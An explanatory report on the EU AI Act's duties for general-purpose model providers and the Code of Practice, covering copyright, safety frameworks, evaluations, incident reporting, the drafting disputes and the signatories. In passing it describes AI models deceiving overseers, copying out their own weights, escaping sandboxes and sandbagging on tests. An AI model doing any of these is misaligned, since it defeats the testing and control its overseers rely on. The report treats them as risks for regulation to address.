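Recital 106 implies that a provider must follow EU copyright rules even if it trained its model entirely outside the EU. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training where copyright protection is weaker. But copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where copying happens normally applies. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais believes the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

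Suppose an American company ignores a Hungarian news site's opt-out, copies the site's articles to servers in Virginia, trains a model there and then offers it in the EU. The publisher would normally have to rely on American copyright law to challenge the copying. If Recital 106 is right, the AI Office could still find that the company had breached Article 53, because its policy did not respect the opt-out.

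The EU can reasonably argue that this is a condition for selling a product in its market. It takes a similar approach to imported goods. From December 2027, for example, it will ban those made with forced labour, wherever the factory is. On this view, the AI Act regulates what the company must do before it offers the model in Europe, rather than extending EU copyright law to Virginia.

Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". If that law does not apply to copying in Virginia, the company can argue that its policy has nothing to comply with there. A recital cannot add a duty that the article lacks. The law professor Alexander Peukert, quoted in *Who Owns the Output* (2025), criticised legislators for having "merged two different types of laws".

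The case for applying the duty abroad is strongest for opt-outs. Article 53 mentions them specifically, and a crawler can obey a robots.txt file from anywhere. Exempting foreign training would also let companies avoid much of the duty by moving their servers. It is harder to argue that a provider must apply the rest of EU copyright law to everything it does in another country.

The Court of Justice may not resolve the question of training outside the EU soon, because Szpunar considers it hypothetical in the Like Company case. Even if the AI Office can enforce opt-outs for such training, the Hungarian publisher would depend on the Office to act. Unlike downstream providers, rightsholders have no formal right under the Act to complain to the Office.

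## What must providers of models with systemic risk do?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The legal text, quoted in RGPD's *Article 55* and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, adds only a little detail. Evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The risk assessment must cover the model's development, release and use. Incident reports must include possible corrective measures.

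These four duties alone don't give a company enough detail to plan a testing programme. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments, which make up its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute), the drafting chairs say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the law.

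This example follows one model through the chapter. The developer is the one from the earlier example, which decided on 2 March to train a model with 405 billion parameters. The example assumes that the year is 2027 and that the developer has signed the Code. The developer plans to release the model on 5 October through a chatbot and a programming interface, and to keep the weights private.

### Planning: the safety framework

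The developer has until 16 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies on the last day, it must have an approved safety framework within four weeks, by 13 April. The Code also sets a limit of two weeks before release, which matters only when a company notifies late or releases quickly. The developer must give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

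A safety framework covers the way a company manages systemic risk across all its models. It must contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, and why it chose them;
- the risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability, that it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards that a model needs once it reaches each tier;
- a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached;
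- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the framework.

Companies were writing such documents before the Code required them. By November 2025 at least 12 had one, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework that follows the Code's structure.

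The Code also suggests how a developer should divide responsibility for risk within the company. A committee of the board should oversee risk management, and the executives who run research or products should manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor them and must not run research or products. Another person, typically the head of internal audit, should check the whole arrangement for the board. A company can organise itself differently, but if it adopts this structure, the Code presumes that it has met the requirement. The separation is sensible because a head of product who also approved the risk assessment would have a reason to rush it to meet the launch date.

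### Training: quick tests and guarded weights

While the model is training, the developer runs the quick tests it chose in its framework. It might schedule one after every 10^25 FLOP, which would mean three tests before the run ends at 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for the full evaluation before release. If one shows a sudden improvement in hacking, the developer has to look more closely or bring the full assessment forward.

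The developer also has something worth stealing long before the release. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Signatories must therefore define a "security goal", which names the attackers that their defences should be able to stop. It has to include:

- outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with good infrastructure but no existing access to the company;
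- insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

The description of the outside group closely matches the attackers at the third of five security levels in a study by the American think tank RAND. An earlier template from METR names that level, SL3, as the minimum. The two higher levels are for attacks by states. The Code also requires developers to consider "other expected threat actors", but lets them decide whether these include foreign intelligence services. Excluding those services would be hard to justify for one of the most capable models in the world.

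To reach the goal, the developer must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and limit how many people and programs can access them. It must also check the backgrounds of staff who might get access, and run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment it should not be able to escape. The Code lists several dozen such measures. The developer can replace one with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce the required protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

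### Which risks must the developer assess?

Before releasing a model, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment by identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one, and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Four risks are on the list for every model:

| Risk | What the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes one more destructive, or could contribute to an accident |
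| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself |
| Cyber offence | Whether it enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

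The developer must then look for other systemic risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. For each potential risk, the developer examines how quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and what might cause it. Possible causes include the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as making things up), the tools it will have access to and how many users it will have.

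Suppose the developer expects 50 million people to use its chatbot and lists mental health as a possible risk. It might conclude that the risk is systemic because so many vulnerable people will talk to the model. It might instead decide that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker chatbots can also encourage someone's delusions. Under the Act's definition, the second conclusion would remove mental health from the assessment.

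The company makes this judgement itself, but must describe its reasoning to the AI Office. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups warned that the third draft turned the investigation of such risks into an "optional risk selection process". The final text is stricter because companies must draw on the examples when they compile their list, but they can still reject all of them. Threats to fundamental rights are also on the Commission's list of large-scale harms, so a company that dismissed them quickly could expect questions.

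### How does it analyse a risk?

The developer begins with risk modelling, in which it works out the steps that could lead from the model to the harm. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve a criminal gang that wants to extort money from hospitals but has no expert hackers. The gang would need to find a flaw in hospital software, write a program to exploit it, get into the network, spread to other machines and encrypt the patient records. The developer can then ask which of these steps the gang could already carry out and which it could carry out only with the model.

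The provider also gathers information from sources other than its own model, such as records of earlier attacks, interviews with experts and forecasts of how quickly the technology will improve. It uses this information to decide what to test. For example, if criminal gangs usually fail at finding new software flaws, testing whether the model can find them is more useful than quizzing it about computer security.

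The evaluations can include question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and "uplift" studies, which compare people who use the model with people who do not. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that the developer has a chance of finding abilities it did not expect. The Code sets three standards for the evaluations before release:

- Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test itself. The sample is large enough, for example, and the model did not see the answers in training.
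- External validity: the result says something about how the model behaves outside the test. Breaking into a simplified practice network may be much easier than breaking into a hospital.
- Reproducibility: other people can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions.

Providers must also get the best performance out of the model during testing, which is known as elicitation. They must try at least as hard as someone seeking to misuse the model would, with similar tools, prompts, computing power and further training. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. Separate tests check how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

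The Code says evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and it suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as evidence. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A provider planning a release on 5 October would therefore have to begin testing by 7 September, which would leave no time to fix any problems.

Finally, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, calls this a major advance because companies had typically compared test scores with capability thresholds rather than estimating the actual risk. The requirement is a major advance, but a company can meet it with a very imprecise estimate. The Code accepts a probability range such as "X-Y%", but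 also a single word such as "moderate", which two developers could use for very different levels of danger.

### When must outsiders test the model?

The provider must have qualified external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions. They need enough access, information, time and computing power to match the quality of the internal team's work. The provider may not store or analyse their tests without their permission.

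Under one of two exceptions, a company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and cannot find anyone suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical because few people have the expertise to test a model for help with biological weapons, and some of them already work for AI companies. But it also gives a company a reason to set its requirements for evaluators too high or to search half-heartedly. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was serious from the explanation in the Model Report.

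The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The company must show, for the risk in question, that:

- it does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- nothing else about the new model, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

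If the developer later releases a smaller, cheaper version of its model with the same safeguards and lower scores on every hacking benchmark, it can skip paying outsiders to test that version for cyber offence, because the company would probably learn little from the tests.

How reliable the comparison is depends on the reference model. Normally, the reference model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. But any model that went on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can also qualify, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If thousands of people have used such a model for years without trouble, that is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for the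 rules. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer then compares its results with the tiers in its framework. For the four risks that every signatory assesses, the tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities the model does not yet have, so that the developer decides what to do before a more capable model arrives.

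Suppose a developer's framework requires strict safeguards once a model reaches its second tier for cyber offence, which means solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks that would take a professional a full day. The developer's model solves 38%. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model, users may later find better ways to prompt it, and safeguards can fail. If the developer has chosen a margin of 15 percentage points, it must treat the tier as reached at 35%, so the model needs the strict safeguards.

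The developer would set these numbers, as the Code does not prescribe any. Reaching a high tier does not necessarily prevent a release. The developer could filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to customers it has checked. It then repeats the assessment with these safeguards in place. If the risk is still unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, it must not proceed with the model's development, release or use. If the model is already in use, the developer may have to restrict access or withdraw it.

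The Code requires a company to stop in some circumstances, but the company defines those circumstances. The company also chooses how many scenarios to consider, how to express the risk and how large a margin to leave. In the Code, "best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as best. "State of the art" is a higher standard, meaning the forefront of research and practice beyond best practice, but neither term sets a level of safety.

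In their statement on the final text, the chairs do not explain why companies set their own level of acceptable risk. The closest thing to a reason is in the chapter's recitals, where Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge" and want to leave room for companies to develop better ones. In an explainer for the third draft, quoted in the civil society letter, the chairs also argued for making compliance easy by building on frameworks that many companies already used. They were defending their list of risks, but the same argument would favour letting companies keep their own thresholds.

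Papadatos accepts that regulators would struggle to set thresholds for every risk while AI risk management is so immature, but argues that they should work towards doing so, as other dangerous industries have. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

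Aviation regulators can learn from decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. A precise legal limit might therefore seem more accurate than it is. But the lack of good methods mainly explains why companies need freedom in how they measure risk. How much risk the public should bear is a political question that better science will not answer. It is hard to see why a company that profits from the release should decide, especially since providers have been vague about their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

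The Code makes it harder for a developer to change its risk tiers shortly before a launch. The developer must set the tiers in advance and justify them to the AI Office. If it later raises a tier because a model has just crossed it, the developer must record how and why it made the change and send the revised tiers to the Office.

### Release: the Model Report

On 5 October at the latest, the developer must give the AI Office access to its Model Report. This is the company's case for releasing the model, and includes:

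- a description of the model, how the company made it, how people will use it and which instructions it should refuse;
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the results of the evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards;
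- any available reports by external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random examples are a useful check on the scores. A score of 38% might be low because the model failed most of the tasks, or because a software error ended half the attempts early. Someone who reads the attempts may notice the error. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

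The company can redact the report only where its own country's national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, which is 26 October in this example. It would still have to promptly send an interim version with its justification for the release and any developments that change the wider risk landscape.

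The report can arrive on the day of release, so the AI Office may not have read it before millions of people start using the model. To prevent a dangerous release, the Office would have to rely on its contact with the developer since the notification in March.

The public may see much less. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, although AI Frontiers lists these summaries among the Code's requirements. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

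### Monitoring after release

Real users do things that testers did not anticipate, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model. It can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, search public forums for signs of misuse, and use privacy-protecting methods to analyse how people use its own chatbot. In July 2026, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how to use such information in risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

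The developer must also give an "adequate number" of independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the researchers must be able to see that too. The company can choose the researchers by criteria that it publishes. It may not sue them or block their accounts over their tests or findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. This protection is valuable because researchers might otherwise breach the company's terms of use by trying to make its model misbehave. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It does not have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to an older one.

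If the model is still among the developer's most capable, the developer must update the Model Report at least every six months, so an update is due by 5 April 2028. The developer can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk. Some changes require an earlier update. For example, if the developer wants to let the model control a web browser in January, and this would materially change what the model can do, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the feature.

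Employees may know about problems that never reach a Model Report. The Code bans retaliation against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The ban is weaker than it looks, because it appears only in a list of examples of a "healthy risk culture", next to anonymous staff surveys. Staff have to rely mainly on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive and the national laws that implement it. The drafting chairs thought these laws had gaps and recommended a special channel for reports about AI. The AI Office opened one in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports.

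### What counts as a serious incident, and how quickly must the developer report it?

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

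The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The Act says only that companies must report without undue delay, while the Code gives a deadline for each type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
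| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline is counted from the day the company knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If the police tell the company on 10 January 2028 that a gang used its model to break into a hospital's network, the first report is due by 15 January. If the attack also did lasting damage to the hospital's ability to operate, the report is due by 12 January. Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and it can take time to find out why a patient died.

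The first report on a serious incident covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the root cause, including which safeguards failed. The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

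The definition is broad but can be difficult to apply to a model. If a gang also used three other programs and a stolen password, the developer has to decide whether its model indirectly "led to" the attack. It may never learn that the gang used its model. The Code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in news and police reports, social media and research papers, and to tell customers how to report them. A near miss, such as an attack the hospital stopped in time, has no reporting deadline of its own, but the developer may have to update its Model Report because of it. The 2026 incidents with AI agents also raised the question of whether these duties apply before a model is on the market.

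Companies that build high-risk systems have a separate duty to report incidents under Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover models. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies subject to both reporting duties to align their procedures where possible. Once the high-risk rules apply, one case of discrimination by the recruitment agency's ranking tool could lead the agency to report on its system and the developer to report on its model.

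By 5 October 2028, a year after the release, the developer must review its safety framework. It must check whether the framework is still adequate for the models it expects to build over the next 12 months. It must also check whether it has followed the framework and list any occasions when it did not. The Code requires it to send the AI Office any new version of the framework but does not mention sending the review, so the Office may have to ask for the list.

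## How was the Code of Practice written, and what was disputed?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, while about a thousand participants commented on their drafts. AI developers got much of what they wanted on discrimination, copyright and performance indicators. They had less success on outside testing, where the final text is in some ways stricter than an earlier compromise.

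### The drafters and their timetable

The AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part on 30 July 2024, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs, who were supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups:

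- transparency and copyright, under the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, a law professor who has himself criticised the Act's copyright duty;
- risk assessment, under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald;
- technical ways of reducing risk, under Yoshua Bengio;
- risk management inside companies, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

| Version | Published | Deadline for comments |
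|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The schedule was tight. The chairs received 354 written responses to the first draft and published the second three weeks after the comment deadline. The third draft came out about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It attracted so much criticism that the drafters paused and consulted developers again, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months, and companies received the final text only 23 days before their duties began.

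The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). They found that it adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

### Which risks must every developer assess?

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to address: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Companies could add others, such as threats to privacy.

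The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) treated automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight, which left five mandatory risks. It also introduced a list of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. Critics objected that this made many fundamental rights optional. However, the second draft required companies to consider such risks, while the first had said only that companies "may" look at them.

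The larger change came in the third draft, which moved discrimination to the optional list. Companies would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change in identical wording. The investigation drew on confidential lobby papers and interviews with participants. The matching passages suggest that the companies coordinated their lobbying, but don't prove that the lobbying persuaded the drafters.

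According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' own reason was that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for fundamental rights. In the running example, the recruitment agency would have to check whether its ranking tool discriminates.

The digital rights organisation CDT disagreed. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the most capable models amplify existing harms because so many applications depend on them, and noted that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A joint civil society letter published by CDT (2025) cited a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as evidence that developers could identify such risks in practice. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also told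 Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of their "great concern", Corporate Europe Observatory reports.

The drafters had a good reason to make the agency responsible for its tool, but the agency may be unable to correct a bias in the model itself. A better argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate, though Recital 110 makes this less clear-cut.

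The final text requires companies to assess four specified risks and leaves discrimination among the examples they must draw on when looking for other risks. Developers therefore won the main point, but civil society gained a requirement that companies consider discrimination.

### Outside testing before release

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing", by the AI Office or outside evaluators, before the release of any model with systemic risk. The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

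The second draft required a company to get an outside assessment of a risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified evaluator could rely on its own tests.

The drafters explained this compromise in a note. Developers had told them there were too few evaluators and that mandatory testing could become a system of official approval, while other participants wanted testing to be mandatory. The drafters reassured developers that they could disagree with an evaluator's recommendations and would not have to submit the results before release.

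The final text makes outside evaluation the normal requirement again. It keeps the exception for providers that search for an outside evaluator and can't find one, but sets stricter conditions for skipping outside evaluation when a model resembles an existing one. Supporters of outside testing regained some of what they had lost in the second draft.

Developers got more of what they wanted on the timing and content of their reports. The first draft would have required them to send the AI Office, before release, the same safety report they used for their own decision. Some participants objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin. The drafters removed the requirement that the reports be identical. The objection was reasonable, but the AI Office can now be less sure that it sees the evidence executives used to make their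 decision.

Independent researchers got a slightly shorter wait before they can publish findings about a model. One proposed indicator in the second draft would have let them publish after giving the company 60 days' notice. The final Code normally limits the wait to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

### Copyright

BusinessEurope, an association of employers' federations, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had fought the copyright measures much harder than it had fought outside evaluation.

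| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from other organisations | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances from suppliers and, where these are insufficient, examine samples | No comparable commitment |
| Pirate websites | Exclude them, for example by using the Commission's watch list | Exclude widely known commercial sites | Exclude sites that courts or authorities have identified |
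| Summary of the company's copyright policy | Not required | Must publish | Encouraged to publish |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Encouraged to accept | Must accept, except small and medium-sized companies | Must accept |

Google and Microsoft argued that the proposed checks would force them to prove that they had complied with copyright law, reversing the normal burden of proof. The third draft replaced the commitment to check datasets from other organisations with a commitment to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. The final text dropped this commitment.

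The second draft could have required a company to examine random samples of a Common Crawl snapshot before training on it. This might have revealed that whoever compiled the dataset had ignored opt-outs on a large scale. An illustrator still would not have learned whether the snapshot contained her picture, because the drafters did not expect companies to check every work.

Authors' organisations wanted much more. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a list of every title used, authors could neither complain nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. The Code never required such a list. The first draft required companies to give the AI Office, on request, information about their data sources and permissions to use protected works, but the second draft's copyright measures omitted this requirement.

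Rightsholders gained a mandatory complaints procedure and, as IAPP notes, a commitment not to bypass paywalls. But developers gained more overall, because the Code no longer requires them to check the origin of other people's datasets.

### Indicators and detail

The drafters originally planned to attach "key performance indicators" to the Code's measures. The first draft had almost none, but the second had dozens of provisional ones. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the rules "overly prescriptive", and Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, and the final text did not restore them.

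Some of them would have been poor measures of safety. For instance, one measured the share of a company's risk tiers for which it had either described safeguards or stated that none existed. A company could have reached the 100% target by stating that it had no safeguards.

The loss of common risk tiers was more serious. Under the second draft, companies would have defined their tiers on a comparable scale where possible and followed any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final text lets each company set its own limit.

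The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. But some that remained became more precise. The second draft required companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the final text sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

The public gets less information than the drafters first proposed. The first draft would have required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The final text requires only summaries, and not in every case.

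### Calls to delay the rules

The US government also opposed the Code. Its mission to the EU criticised the text in a letter to the Commission (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and urged the EU to pause the Act's implementation. The letter probably does not explain the concessions in the third draft, because Bloomberg reported on it at the end of April 2025, seven weeks after that draft, and developers had been lobbying for the concessions since at least January.

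In early July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, joined the calls for delay and asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties for model providers began on schedule in August.

Businesses had more success with the rest of the Act. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules amid growing pressure from companies and lobby groups. This proposal led to the AI Omnibus.

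### Did developers have privileged access?

Developers met the chairs in "provider workshops" that most participants could not attend. The drafters openly listed these workshops as part of the process. Article 56 of the Act also gives developers a special role by letting the AI Office invite them to participate in drafting, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The dispute is about whether this arrangement gave developers too much influence.

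Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies, nearly half the total, were on the reported invitation list for the workshops. About 350 other organisations had to rely mainly on written comments and large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not use a chat function or unmute themselves.

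The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. According to a participant from the human rights organisation Article 19, civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

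Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. This was true of the process as a whole, but it doesn't refute the complaint about separate meetings.

The campaigners also questioned whether the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process were independent. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several developers, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

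The Commission did not reply to the campaigners before they published their findings. In June 2025 the campaigners said it had still not responded (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). They took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission had described the drafting as inclusive and transparent, but there is no sign that it publicly answered the specific allegations.

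In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access during the final phase too. The public had no draft to comment on between March and July, so it is hard to trace who influenced the last changes. Not all of those changes favoured developers, since the final text strengthened the duty to look for risks beyond the mandatory four. The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act endorsed the final code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*.

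The evidence for unequal access is fairly strong. The evidence that this access changed the text is strongest in the case of discrimination, where the drafters' change closely matches the companies' request.

### How can the Code change?

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging reviews and updates of the Code, especially as technical standards emerge. The Code's early drafters saw it as a bridge to those standards and expected to adapt it as AI advanced. There is no sign that a formal revision began in 2026.

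Instead, the AI Office has been clarifying the existing text with signatories. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk because other models already pose a similar danger. The Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The Office also expects rightsholders to be notified automatically when signatories change their information about web crawlers and opt-outs.

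On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for companies.

Such guidance can settle what an existing commitment means, but making discrimination a mandatory risk again or restoring the checks on other organisations' datasets would require a new version of the Code.

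## Which companies signed the Code, and what does signing change in law?

Most of the leading American and European developers have signed the whole Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer has signed. Signing changes how a company shows the Commission that it complies with the Act. It doesn't change the company's duties or guarantee that the Commission will find the company compliant.

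### Who has signed?

The Commission keeps a public list of signatories. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- six developers of large, widely used models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
- fifteen other companies: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

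The best-known developers of advanced models have taken these positions:

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

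Not all 21 companies have to write safety frameworks. Article 56, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk commit only to the duties in Article 53. Many of the smaller companies may therefore have signed up only to the duties on documentation and copyright.

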